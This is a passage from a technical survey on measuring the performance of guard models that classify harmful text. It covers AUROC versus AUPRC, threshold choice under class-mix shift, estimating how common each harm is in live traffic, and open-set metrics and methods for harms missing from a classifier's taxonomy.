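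McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. Apart from the effect of prevalence, which is the same for every model tested on the same data, AUROC and AUPRC differ only in how they weight false positives. AUROC weights them equally, while AUPRC divides by *F*(*t*), which is small for high scores, so it gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. Whether that is desirable depends on how the scores are used.

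When a positive is ranked directly below a negative, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more if the pair is higher up. The ranking of eight texts has two such pairs: a violent text (0.90) directly above a self-harm text (0.80), and a benign text (0.60) directly above a self-harm text (0.40). Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

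This emphasis suits a team that can review only the highest-scoring texts. It is a poor fit for a crisis service, because the self-harm texts most likely to be missed have low scores, and raising those scores improves AUPRC the least. McDermott and colleagues argue that when a missed positive is worse than a false alarm, a metric should favour corrections at low scores, however rare the class. AUROC doesn't do this either, but it fits this case better than AUPRC because it doesn't favour corrections at high scores.

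Their second objection is that tuning for AUPRC can be unfair to groups where positives are rarer. They prove that if positives become rare enough in one group, and the model's probabilities are accurate for that group, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the first group, and in one version of the test the second group's AUROC fell. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. On four real tabular datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives but fitted the theory when the shares differed more. For a guard model, the groups might be languages. If threats are more common among the English texts in a test set than among the Thai ones, tuning for AUPRC could favour English.

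The case against AUPRC as a default metric for rare harms seems convincing. AUPRC from a test set where a quarter of the texts are positive doesn't show how many flags will be wrong in traffic where one in a thousand is positive. The remaining argument for AUPRC is that deployers need to know this.

### Comparing classifiers at a fixed threshold

A change in class frequencies can even make a classifier seem better when it isn't. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models to guess how strongly each variable should affect an outcome, then used the guesses to guide simple regression models. For their diabetes dataset, they trained on patients aged 29 or younger, of whom 21.2% were positive, and tested on older patients, of whom 49.5% were positive.

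With the usual threshold of 0.5, the guided model had an F1 of 0.647 on the older patients, 0.089 higher than an ordinary model (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.039 to 0.143). Each model's threshold was then chosen using only the younger patients. It was 0.25 for every model, and the ordinary model's F1 rose to 0.724, nearly twice the gain that the guesses had appeared to give. With the new thresholds, the gains for all four types of guided model were no longer statistically significant, and neither were those on a heart disease dataset. The guided models had scored higher at 0.5 simply because they gave more patients a probability above that threshold, which raises F1 when half of the patients are positive.

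Older patients differ from younger ones in more than how many have diabetes, so the experiment isn't a pure case of label shift, and it doesn't involve text. But the same mistake is easy to make with guard models, which developers often compare at a default threshold of 0.5. Langseth and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold for every model, including baselines, on data with the original class mix. They also recommend metrics that score the probabilities directly, such as log loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the test set, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the true class. Log loss needs no threshold, but because it is an average over texts, it still changes with the class mix.

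There is a simple reason why a threshold suited to one mix can be wrong for another. Even an accurate probability is accurate only for a particular mix. If the old shares are *p*ᵢ and the new ones *q*ᵢ, the corrected probability of class *i* for a text *x* is

*q*(*i* | *x*) = (*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) · *p*(*i* | *x*) / Σⱼ (*q*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ) · *p*(*j* | *x*).

A classifier might give a text a 90% probability of self-harm and a 10% probability of being benign, both accurate for the balanced set. In traffic, self-harm is 250 times rarer and benign text is about four times as common, so the probability of self-harm for the same text is only 0.9%. A deployer who applies this correction and then picks the most probable class will flag far fewer texts. That changes the operating point, so recall changes and the old confusion matrix no longer applies.

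### Re-weighting to a stated class mix

Anyone with a complete row-normalised confusion matrix can work out precision, F1 or accuracy for a different class mix, as in the traffic table above. AUROC and AUPRC for the new mix can be calculated from weighted counts, with each test text of class *i* given the weight *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

Opitz proposes a standard mix in which all classes have equal shares, obtained by multiplying each class's counts by *N*/(*K* · *n*ᵢ). In the traffic example, each self-harm text then counts as 250 texts and each benign text as about a quarter of one. Accuracy becomes 74.3% and self-harm precision 88.2%, the same as on the balanced set. Macro recall is therefore the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally common.

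Opitz also explains macro recall as a bet. A bettor stakes one coin on each label and, if the label is correct, receives one coin divided by the prevalence of the true class. In traffic, a correct self-harm label pays 1,000 coins and a correct benign label pays slightly more than one. The average profit per text is *K* times the macro recall, minus 1, which for the invented classifier is 1.97 coins in both mixes. The metric counts rare classes heavily, so in traffic just 60 correct self-harm labels account for about a fifth of all payouts.

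Giving every class an equal share makes test sets comparable, but it represents a service in which most outputs are harmful. A developer could instead report results for a few realistic class mixes, so that deployers can look up the one closest to their own. If hate and violence stay at their traffic levels, the invented classifier's precision for self-harm is 37% when self-harm makes up 1% of outputs, 5.6% at 0.1% and 0.6% at 0.01%.

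The results are only as accurate as the estimates in the benign row. Suppose the invented classifier's 1% rate of mistaking benign texts for self-harm comes from 10 errors in 1,000 texts. Given sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Self-harm precision in traffic would be 11% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. On the balanced set, the same uncertainty would change precision by only about a percentage point.

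### Estimating the class mix of live traffic

Re-weighting requires the new shares, and a deployer may not know them. Under label shift, the labels that the classifier assigns contain enough information to recover them. If *u*ⱼ is the share of traffic that it labels *j*, then

*u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ · *R*ᵢⱼ for every class *j*.

The matrix comes from a labelled test set, and the shares *u*ⱼ come from counting the labels the classifier assigns in traffic, so there are as many equations as unknown shares *q*ᵢ. Lipton and colleagues' method solves an equivalent equation for the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The equations have a single solution only if no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others. For example, if the classifier assigns each label at the same rate to hate as to violence, their two rows are identical and the equations can't determine how common each class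 is.

In the example, the classifier labels 96.18% of traffic benign, 1.455% hate, 1.288% violence and 1.077% self-harm. Writing *h*, *v* and *s* for the true shares of the three harms, and 1 − *h* − *v* − *s* for the benign share, the equations for the harm labels become

0.69*h* + 0.14*v* − 0.01*s* = 0.00455

0.12*h* + 0.69*v* + 0.09*s* = 0.00288

0.01*h* + 0.04*v* + 0.59*s* = 0.00077.

The solution is *h* = 0.6%, *v* = 0.3% and *s* = 0.1%, which matches the true traffic mix. Counting the labels would have given 1.077% for self-harm, more than ten times its true share.

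The method is fragile because the right-hand sides can be small. Each is a label's share minus the 1% that would arise if every text were benign. For self-harm, that leaves only 0.077 points of the 1.077%. Suppose the classifier labels 1.1% of benign texts in traffic as self-harm, while the matrix still lists 1.0%. Solving the equations then gives a self-harm share of about 0.27%, nearly three times the true share. If the rate in traffic is instead 0.9%, the result is −0.07%, which is impossible. The same 0.1-point error in the rate for hate would raise its estimated share from 0.6% to about 0.74%, which is bad but usable.

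With 1,000 benign test texts, the benign rate has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 10,000 texts. Even if the confusion matrix were known exactly, the number of self-harm labels in 100,000 outputs would vary by chance, giving the estimate of 0.1% a standard error of nearly 0.06 points.

Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, asks whether a method would give the right class shares if it had data on the whole population, and finds that the two-class version of the matrix method would. He treats this as a minimum requirement, because a method that meets it may still make large errors on a finite sample.

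Another method that passes his test uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels:

1. Start with the shares in the original data as a guess.
2. Correct every text's class probabilities for the guessed shares, using the formula for *q*(*i* | *x*) above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all texts to get a new guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which this method consistently beat the matrix method when the probabilities were corrected first. But it needs accurate probabilities for every class, and many guard models are overconfident or return no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that first counts the labels of the texts the classifier is most confident about, then updates the class shares one text at a time. They report better results than the older method on two sets of small images,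 one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, but this is weak evidence that the variant would work for a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

### When the texts within a class change

Every calculation so far assumes that the rows of the matrix stay fixed. Tasche, citing Fawcett and Flach (2005), writes that this assumption is appropriate when an instance's class causes its features. Fawcett and Flach were replying to Webb and Ting, who had warned against using error rates measured under one class distribution to predict performance under another.

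Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example fits the description, since the disease causes the shadows on the X-ray. Harmful text fits less well, because annotators call a text hateful because of what it says, and it would be odd to say that the label caused the wording. When hate becomes more common, the cause is often an event that also changes its content, such as an attack that sets off abuse of one group. A classifier might be better or worse at recognising that abuse than the hate in its test set.

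How finely the classes are divided matters too. In the running example, label shift holds for the four classes but not for the two classes "benign" and "harmful", because the harmful class contains less self-harm in traffic than in the test set. With two classes, the matrix method reduces to

*π* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With a flag rate of 3.82%, a false positive rate of 3% and the balanced set's recall of 81.7%, the estimated share of harmful texts is (3.82 − 3) / (81.7 − 3) = 1.04%, against a true 1.00%. The error is small, but a similar change among benign texts would affect the estimate much more because there are so many of them.

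*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard for user prompts in 46 languages, divides false positives on benign text into two kinds. Boundary false positives are harmless prompts that share a topic or vocabulary with a harm, such as questions about chemical safety, reporting on terrorism or requests for support after self-harm. Baseline false positives are everyday requests that aren't close to any harm. The paper uses this split to build training data, with about 603,000 harmless boundary examples and 216,000 baseline ones, but doesn't report a separate error rate for each kind.

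An invented split of the running example's benign class shows what such rates would add. Suppose that the classifier flags 1% of ordinary benign texts and 9% of borderline ones:

| Source of benign texts | Borderline share | False-positive rate | Precision of flags in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 25% | 3.0% | 22% |
| Normal traffic | 2% | 1.2% | 43% |
| Traffic during a major attack in the news | 10% | 1.8% | 32% |

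In the last column, the harmful texts stay the same and make up 1% of outputs throughout. The share of benign texts is also constant, so a developer who checked only the class mix would see no shift. Estimating the class mix also fails. In normal traffic the classifier would flag about 2.0% of outputs, less than the 3% expected from benign texts alone, and the two-class formula would put the share of harmful outputs at −1.3%. A developer could at least tell from a negative estimate that something is wrong, but if borderline texts were more common in traffic than in the test set, the formula would give a believable overestimate.

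Published results for the smaller HaloGuard model suggest that false-positive rates on benign text can differ this much in practice. Its rate was 16.2% for European languages and Hebrew, 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% for South Asian ones. Suppose a service with these error rates handled only European languages and Hebrew, then expanded until a fifth of its benign prompts were in South Asian languages. Its false-positive rate would rise from 16% to about 27%, even if the share of harmful prompts stayed the same.

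The comparison with English is less clear because the table of results by language gives an English rate of 22.1%, while the accompanying text uses 4.3%, the average over seven English benchmarks. The cause of the differences is also uncertain. The developers attribute them to the small share of harmful examples in the South and Southeast Asian training data (28.7% and 30.1%), but their figures show smaller shares for the European languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did much better.

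Mistakes in the test labels make the rows more uncertain. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes 51.5% of 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks to wrong labels. Correcting these labels lowered the smaller model's false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2% and its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers judged the cases by their own policy. They also reviewed only apparent errors, so they missed cases where the model and the label were both wrong. Even so, a one-percentage-point correction to the false-positive rate is ten times the error that ruined the self-harm estimate above.

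Deployers can measure the benign row on their own traffic. If people label a random sample of 10,000 outputs, about 9,900 will be benign, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 3% with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The sample would contain too few self-harm texts to measure recall, so the self-harm row would still have to come from a test set. Combining traffic and test-set data in this way removes the largest source of error in the precision figures. It doesn't help if the harmful texts in traffic differ from those in the test set, and it requires people to read users' conversations, which privacy rules may forbid.

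## How each metric counts a harm that nobody listed

A shift in class frequencies rescales the rows of a confusion matrix, but a harm outside the taxonomy has no row. Suppose traffic in the running example gains 200 outputs that coach a user to isolate a partner from friends and family. The invented classifier has harm labels only for hate, violence and self-harm, so none of its labels fits. It labels 160 of these outputs benign, 10 hate, 10 violence and 20 self-harm.

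It therefore flags 40 of the 200 (20%), and the other 160 reach users. The table shows that the usual metrics reflect little of this. The middle column includes the novel texts in the test set but scores only the four listed classes. The last column counts the novel category as a fifth class and as a harm.

| Metric | Before | Four classes scored | Five classes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
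| Macro recall | 74.3% | 74.3% | 59.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 44.0% | 43.8% | 35.1% |
| Self-harm precision | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Recall for flagging any harm | 85.0% | 85.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.2 points because the novel texts make up only 0.2% of traffic. It would be 96.5% whether the classifier flagged all 200 of them or none, since any label it can assign them counts as wrong. Macro recall drops further in the last column because the classifier has no label for the new class, so its recall there is zero. Any four-class classifier would lose a fifth of its score this way, however it treated the new harm.

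Recall for flagging any harm is the only metric in the table that rises when the classifier flags more of the novel texts. It would be 70.8% if the classifier flagged none of them and 87.5% if it flagged them all.

One-versus-rest scoring, by contrast, favours a classifier that lets novel harms through. In the self-harm test, the 180 novel texts that the classifier did not label as self-harm count as correct rejections, and the 20 that it did count as false positives. A classifier that passed all 200 as benign would have a self-harm precision of 5.6%, while one that blocked all 200 as self-harm would have a precision of 4.7%. That ranking is fair if the label has to be right, but a deployer who wants harmful text stopped would prefer the second classifier. One-versus-benign scoring excludes the novel texts.

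Once someone has noticed the new harm and collected examples, a developer can add a row for it to the confusion matrix. In this case, the classifier labels 80% of the examples benign, 5% hate, 5% violence and 10% self-harm. The row has no diagonal entry because the classifier has no category for the new harm, but it does show that 80% of the examples got through.

Before that happens, annotators who use the old taxonomy may well label the 200 texts benign. The 160 misses would then count as correct, and the 40 useful flags would count as false alarms. Precision for plain flagging would fall from 22.3% to 22.0%, but with correct labels it would rise to 23.1%.

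### Flagging, recognising and naming

The right metric depends on what the classifier should do with a new harm. There are three possible aims:

- Flagging: the classifier marks the text as harmful, under any category. The measure is the share of novel texts flagged (20% in the example), next to the share of benign texts flagged by mistake (3%).
- Recognising: the classifier, or a separate monitor, reports that the text fits none of the listed classes, so that people can look at it. The measure is how well a score separates novel texts from all the others.
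- Naming: the classifier puts the text in a category of its own. Someone has to define the category first, and after that ordinary recall and precision apply.

A classifier can meet one aim and still miss another. If it labels all 200 texts as self-harm, it flags every one, but the only trace of a new category is a rise in self-harm labels from 1,077 to 1,277. If it reports all 200 as unknown, it has recognised every one as new, but users are no safer unless the system blocks or holds unknown text. Naming the new category doesn't require retraining if the guard has an editable category list, as Llama Guard does.

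When new harms are rare, reviewers also have to read many false reports to find them. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of 200 novel texts and wrongly reports 1% of 100,000 other texts as novel. Reviewers would receive 160 correct reports and 1,000 false ones, so about one report in seven would be right.

### Metrics from open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that encounter classes missing from their training data. Most of the work is on images. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) divide unknown classes into two groups: those that developers have examples of and can use in training as "background", and those that appear only in testing. A novel harm belongs to the second group.

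The simplest way to recognise inputs from unknown classes is to reject any whose highest class probability is below a threshold *θ*. This often fails. When Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on Devanagari characters, it gave most of them a high score for some digit.

They proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to measure how well a classifier both labels known inputs and rejects unknown ones. It plots two rates as *θ* changes. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, define them as

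CCR(*θ*) = (known texts with the right label and a probability of at least *θ*) / (all known texts)

FPR(*θ*) = (unknown texts whose most probable class reaches *θ*) / (all unknown texts).

CCR stands for correct classification rate. The positives on this curve are the known classes, so a novel text that the classifier confidently calls benign counts as a false positive, although a deployer would call it a miss.

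AUROC for known versus unknown texts replaces CCR with the share of known texts whose confidence reaches *θ*, whether or not their predicted labels are right. Here are six texts with invented scores, where confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

| Text | True class | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Benign | 0.95 |
| 2 | Hate | Violence | 0.90 |
| 3 | Novel | Benign | 0.85 |
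| 4 | Violence | Violence | 0.80 |
| 5 | Self-harm | Self-harm | 0.70 |
| 6 | Novel | Self-harm | 0.50 |

At *θ* = 0.80, the classifier accepts texts 1 to 4. Texts 1 and 4 have the right label, so CCR is 2/4. The classifier also accepts one of the two novel texts, so FPR is 1/2. Pairing each of the four known texts with each of the two novel texts gives eight pairs. The known text has the higher confidence in six of them, so AUROC is 0.75.

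*OpenAUC* (2022) proposes a single number that also checks the label. With *K* for the known texts, *U* for the unknown ones and *s* for confidence, it is

OpenAUC = (1 / (|*K*| · |*U*|)) · Σ 1[the label of *i* is right] · 1[*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ], summed over every *i* in *K* and *j* in *U*.

Text 2 has the wrong label, so its two pairs no longer count, and OpenAUC is 4/8, or 0.50. The area under the OSCR curve is also 0.50 for these texts.

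Publishing AUROC and ordinary accuracy side by side would not give the same information as OpenAUC. If the classifier mislabelled text 5 instead of text 2, AUROC would still be 0.75 and three of the four known labels would still be right. But OpenAUC would rise to 5/8, because text 5 has a higher confidence than only one of the novel texts. The higher score is reasonable because any threshold above 0.70 rejects text 5, so its wrong label does no harm, while the wrong label on text 2 is still output at thresholds up to 0.90.

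*OpenAUC* also proposes that a metric should require the classifier to label known inputs correctly, require it to recognize unknown inputs, not depend on a threshold, and be a single number. AUROC does not require correct labels on known inputs. The OSCR curve meets every requirement except being a single number.

The open-set F-score, which combines precision and recall averaged over the known classes alone, is a worse measure of whether a classifier recognises new harms. Suppose that two classifiers with an "unknown" output differ only in how they label 50 hateful texts and the test set's 50 novel texts. The first labels the novel texts "unknown" and the hateful texts "violence", and the second does the reverse. Both have 50 misses for hate and 50 false alarms for violence, so their F-scores are the same, even though the second has recognised none of the novel texts. *Large-Scale Open-Set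 Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) adds that researchers who use macro-F1 in open-set work often tune a separate threshold for each class on the test set itself.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that the area under the OSCR curve can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes. An area of 0.70 could therefore come from a classifier with 70% accuracy that rejects unknowns perfectly, or from one with 95% accuracy that rejects them badly.

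### The dispute over AUROC

Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set classification because it measures only whether a classifier can tell known classes from unknown ones and ignores errors among the known classes. They compared 15 combinations of training and rejection methods on three sets of images. In every set, a method that thresholded the maximum logit, the network's raw score for the most likely class, had the highest AUROC, but other methods were often better at particular false-positive rates.

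The table shows two of their results. The known classes were 116 kinds of dog, the unknowns were not animals, and both methods used the same trained network. OpenMax, the second method, adjusts the scores according to how far an image's internal features lie from the average for each class.

| | Maximum logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, known against unknown | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| CCR at an FPR of 0.1% | 21.1% | 36.2% |
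| CCR at an FPR of 1% | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| CCR at an FPR of 10% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy on known classes | 68.4% | 68.9% |

A developer who wanted to let through no more than one unknown in a thousand should clearly choose OpenMax, despite its lower AUROC. But this example only weakly supports the stated objection, because the two methods are almost equally accurate on the known classes, so errors among those classes can't explain the reversal. It more likely happens because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and nine-tenths of that average comes from false-positive rates above 10%.

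The area under the OSCR curve has the same weakness. At false-positive rates above 10%, the CCR of both methods lies between 67% and 69%, so their areas must be close too. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) use the area in *GHOST* but caution that it shares many of AUROC's problems, because it combines thresholds in a way that no working system does. The evidence favours reporting CCR at a few low false-positive rates rather than replacing one area with another.

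Bisgin and colleagues do not compute the area, partly because some methods give so many inputs a probability of 1 that no threshold brings the false-positive rate down, and their curves stop short. Instead, they add up CCR at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting zero wherever a method can't reach the rate. Guard models could easily have this problem, since the reasoning guard described earlier put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

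There is a reasonable case for keeping AUROC. *Towards Effective Open-set Graph Class-incremental Learning* (2025) reports it alongside the area under the OSCR curve because only some of the methods it compares come with a threshold. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which is about identifying radio transmitters, also reports both. If AUROC is high and the OSCR area is low, the scores separate known from unknown inputs well, but the classifier gives known inputs the wrong labels. AUROC also suits a monitor that runs beside a guard model and only has to find unfamiliar text, since the monitor assigns no labels. It is too incomplete to be the headline figure for the guard itself because it doesn't measure whether the guard's labels are correct.

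Another option is operational open-set accuracy, which fixes the threshold before testing at the value that gives the best result on validation data. *COSTARR* (2025) illustrates the metric's purpose with an engineer who must predict a system's accuracy before deploying it. *SmoothOperator* (2026) rejects the metric because the validation data must include stand-ins for the unknowns, often from a different dataset. It instead reports CCR at a false-positive rate of 5%.

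That rate avoids the stand-ins only in a published comparison, where the test set supplies the unknowns. A deployer setting a 5% threshold in advance would also need examples of unknown text. The radio paper's method suits this purpose better because it chooses the threshold from known examples alone, then reports the share of unknowns that get past it. For a guard model, a developer could choose the threshold that rejects 1% of listed text, then measure how many texts from a held-out harm category the guard accepts.

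All these figures depend on which unknown classes the test contains. When Bisgin and colleagues drew known and unknown classes from the same broad groups of animals, plants and objects, OpenMax's CCR at a 1% false-positive rate was 29.1%, about half its value when the known classes were dogs and the unknown ones were non-animals. Accuracy on the known classes was 76.0%, higher than in the dog test. A new harm that resembles benign text or a listed harm would presumably be similarly hard to detect.

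### When benign is a known class

In an image test, accepting an unknown as any known class counts as the same error. A harm classifier has benign among its known classes, so this error can either let a harmful text through or flag it. With no threshold, the invented classifier assigns all 200 novel texts to known classes, so its FPR is 100%, although it flags 20% of them and lets 80% through as benign. A classifier that labelled all 200 as self-harm would have the same FPR but would flag every text.

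A developer can adapt OSCR by splitting FPR into these two parts. For each held-out harm, the developer would report the shares of texts accepted as benign, accepted as a listed harm, and rejected as unknown. The deployer decides what happens to rejected text. If the system shows it to the user anyway, rejecting it protects the user no better than labeling it benign.

The benign class also makes novel harms harder to detect. Object detectors often have a background class for anything that is not of interest, and assigning an unfamiliar object to it is correct. A guard model's benign class is for text that fits none of the listed harms, but an unlisted harm also meets that definition. A guard that has learned the definition well may therefore label new harms benign with high confidence.

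Dhamija and colleagues criticise background classes for another reason, that a limited set of training examples can't represent everything a system should reject. They train networks to be uncertain about unknown inputs. For a background example *x*, the training loss is

−(1/*C*) · Σ log *S*_c(*x*), summed over the *C* known classes,

where *S*_c(*x*) is the probability given to class *c*. The loss is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. For the invented classifier that would mean 25% each for benign, hate, violence and self-harm. A system that adds up the harm probabilities would flag such a text at 75%, while one that needs a single harm to reach 50% would let it through. With a benign class, maximum uncertainty has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the rule for flagging.

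CCR also changes, because it counts texts rather than classes. When *θ* is zero, CCR equals accuracy on the known classes, which in traffic depends mostly on benign text. Rabinowitz and colleagues compute CCR for each class at a shared threshold, then report the mean and how much the classes differ. In their image tests, these differences became large as the threshold rose to reject more unknowns. In a guard model, a threshold meant to catch new harms could reject mostly self-harm texts, and CCR would barely change if most of the texts it counts are benign.

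The AUROC for separating unknown from known texts depends on the class mix, as one-versus-rest AUROC does. Suppose a monitor's score has an AUROC of 0.95 for novel against benign texts but only 0.60 for novel texts against each listed harm. The overall AUROC is 0.95 in traffic, where nearly all known text is benign, and 0.69 on the balanced set. The higher figure would suit a deployer who wants to separate the new harm from benign traffic, while the lower one is a warning for a reviewer who has to find it among other harmful texts.

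### When the class mix changes and a new harm arrives

New harms rarely arrive while everything else stands still. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study the case where the mix of known classes changes and a new class appears at the same time. Their example is a diagnostic system that must cope with the usual changes in disease rates when COVID-19 arrives. The label-shift assumption still holds for the *k* known classes. With *p* again for the old distribution and *q* for the new, open-set label shift means that

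*q*(*x* | *y* = *j*) = *p*(*x* | *y* = *j*) for *j* = 1, …, *k*, and *p*(*y* = *k* + 1) = 0.

The developer has labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and wants to know each class's share of the new data, including class *k* + 1.

The matrix method from the previous section can't supply this, because it divides the novel texts among the old classes. In the running example, it would count the 200 novel texts as roughly 153 benign, 30 self-harm, 11 hateful and 6 violent. The estimated share of self-harm would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. The result wouldn't look wrong, because the equations would still have an exact solution.

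Without further assumptions, no method can find the new class's share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show why. Take any number *ρ* between 0 and 1, reduce every known share *q*ⱼ to *ρq*ⱼ, and assign the texts this removes to the new class. The new class's share becomes

1 − *ρ*(1 − *q*ₖ₊₁),

and the traffic as a whole looks exactly the same. With *ρ* = 0.99, a new harm that makes up 0.2% of traffic becomes one that makes up 1.2% and happens to include a hundredth of all the benign, hateful, violent and self-harm texts. Unlabelled data can't rule that out.

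Garg and colleagues give conditions that do rule it out:

- Weak positivity is necessary. Some kinds of text must never occur in the new class, and among them no known class may have a profile that is a combination of the others'.
- Strong positivity is sufficient. Every known class must have some kinds of text that occur in no other class, old or new.
- Separability is also sufficient. The new class must never produce a text that a known class could produce, and the known classes' profiles must again be distinct.

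Strong positivity is the easiest to picture. Suppose that 10% of benign outputs are recipes and that no harmful outputs are. If recipes make up 9.88% of traffic, then 98.8% of traffic is benign. The same method gives 0.6% for hate, 0.3% for violence and 0.1% for self-harm, which leaves 0.2% for the new harm.

A rare harm's share is hard to estimate this way because it is what remains after subtracting a much larger number. If the 10% comes from 1,000 benign test texts, it has a standard error of nearly one percentage point. The estimated benign share could easily be off by nine points, more than forty times the size of the new class. Reducing the error in the benign share to 0.1 points would take about nine million benign texts, or about 110,000 if the distinctive texts made up 90% of the benign class instead of 10%.

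Garg and colleagues built a method on strong positivity, called PULSE, that works in stages:

1. Train a classifier on the old, labelled data.
2. For each known class, find a score above which nearly all texts belong to that class, and use those texts to estimate the relative shares of the known classes.
3. Resample the old data to match these shares.
4. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled old data from the new class, while re-estimating the new class's share.
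5. Combine the two classifiers into one with *k* + 1 classes.

On newsgroup posts sorted by topic, with some topics held back as the new class, PULSE classified 62.2% of posts correctly, compared with 39.3% for the original classifier, which could not predict the new class. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was off by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 16 or more for the other methods tested. This is a good result for that problem, but the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the data in the seven datasets used. An estimate that is off by six points would be useless for a harm that makes up 0.2% of traffic.

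The second step would also be hard for a guard model. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that PULSE can fail if no score isolates a nearly pure group for each class. If traffic contained 100 self-harm texts and 99,000 benign ones, and 0.1% of the benign texts scored above the cut-off, about half the group above it would be benign.

Text harms may also violate the conditions themselves. Separability seems unlikely to hold for a harm such as manipulation, because a message that urges someone to stop seeing a friend can be manipulative in one conversation and good advice in another. Strong positivity is a weaker condition, but the whole framework assigns each text a single class, and a text can belong to both a new harm and a listed one.

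Benign text also changes, which is a larger worry. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove that strong positivity is no longer enough if the content of the known classes can shift. For any algorithm, they can construct a case that satisfies strong positivity, and that some classifier could solve perfectly, where the algorithm is wrong at least half the time on average. For example, a harmless new craze looks like a new class when a program compares old traffic with new.

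Chaudhari and colleagues offer a solution that requires separability and also assumes that known classes in the new data contain only kinds of text that the old data could contain. They tested it on product reviews and images. It did particularly well against competing methods when the new class was small, but it would still fail in the case of the craze.

### Allowing the new class to overlap

Liu and colleagues replace separability with an assumption about the shape of the classes. They take one known class as a baseline, which could be benign, with an unknown distribution *f*₀(*x*). Every other class, including the new one, must satisfy

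*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) · exp(*α*ₖ + *β*ₖ · *φ*(*x*)),

where *φ*(*x*) is a list of numerical features of the text, and *α*ₖ and *β*ₖ are constants to estimate. In other words, the logarithm of how much more common a text is in class *k* than in the baseline must be a weighted sum of its features. The model is semiparametric because it restricts the ratios between classes but leaves *f*₀ free.

The new class may now overlap with the old ones, but it can't absorb a hundredth of every known class, as in the example above. Its ratio to the baseline would then be a sum of several exponentials, and the model allows only one. With this restriction, the shares have a single solution if the classes have different *β*ₖ and the new class is present.

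The method alternates between estimating each unlabelled item's class probabilities and refitting the model by ordinary logistic regression with those probabilities as weights. It also provides confidence intervals for the shares, which the researchers believe are the first valid ones for this problem. These intervals may be the most useful part for a deployer, because one that reaches nearly to zero would show that the data can't establish that a new class exists.

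In simulations with three known classes and a new one that made up 40% of the data, their estimates were off on average by at most 1% of the true share, while PULSE's were off by 4% to 12.5%. The comparison favoured their method because the simulated data followed their model exactly and violated PULSE's conditions.

A test on real data, with mobile phones in four price ranges, is more balanced. The most expensive range was the new class.

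| Price range | True share | Liu and colleagues | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5–23.0% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6–21.0% | 13.3% |
| High | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0–21.4% | 36.8% |
| Very high (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7–44.2% | 38.8% |

The paper's method was far better on the known classes, but PULSE came marginally closer on the new one. Either would have worked equally well for estimating only how common the new class was.

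Estimates for a rare harm in text will probably be less precise. The phones have 20 features, while the internal representations that a guard model could supply as *φ*(*x*) usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The program would have to learn the new harm's *β*ₖ from 200 unlabelled texts mixed with 100,000 others. Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional data to future work and acknowledge that the exponential form may be wrong for some data. With a new class this small, even a slight misfit in the benign class could make the program detect a nonexistent harm or miss a real one.

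## What tests on unseen categories and datasets have found

Researchers can't test a classifier on a harm nobody has thought of, so they use stand-ins. They delete a known category from the classifier's list, apply a taxonomy that wasn't used in its training, or leave one of the available datasets out of its training. These tests differ in what is new to the classifier, and most report only a single F1 or accuracy figure for safe versus harmful. Many also use user prompts instead of AI outputs.

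### Deleting categories from the list

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for text and images to notice when a harm fits none of the categories in its instructions. They collected about 87,000 examples and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories with 28 subcategories. During training, they deleted random categories from the instructions. If the right category was missing, the guard had to report this and suggest a name for it of about four words.

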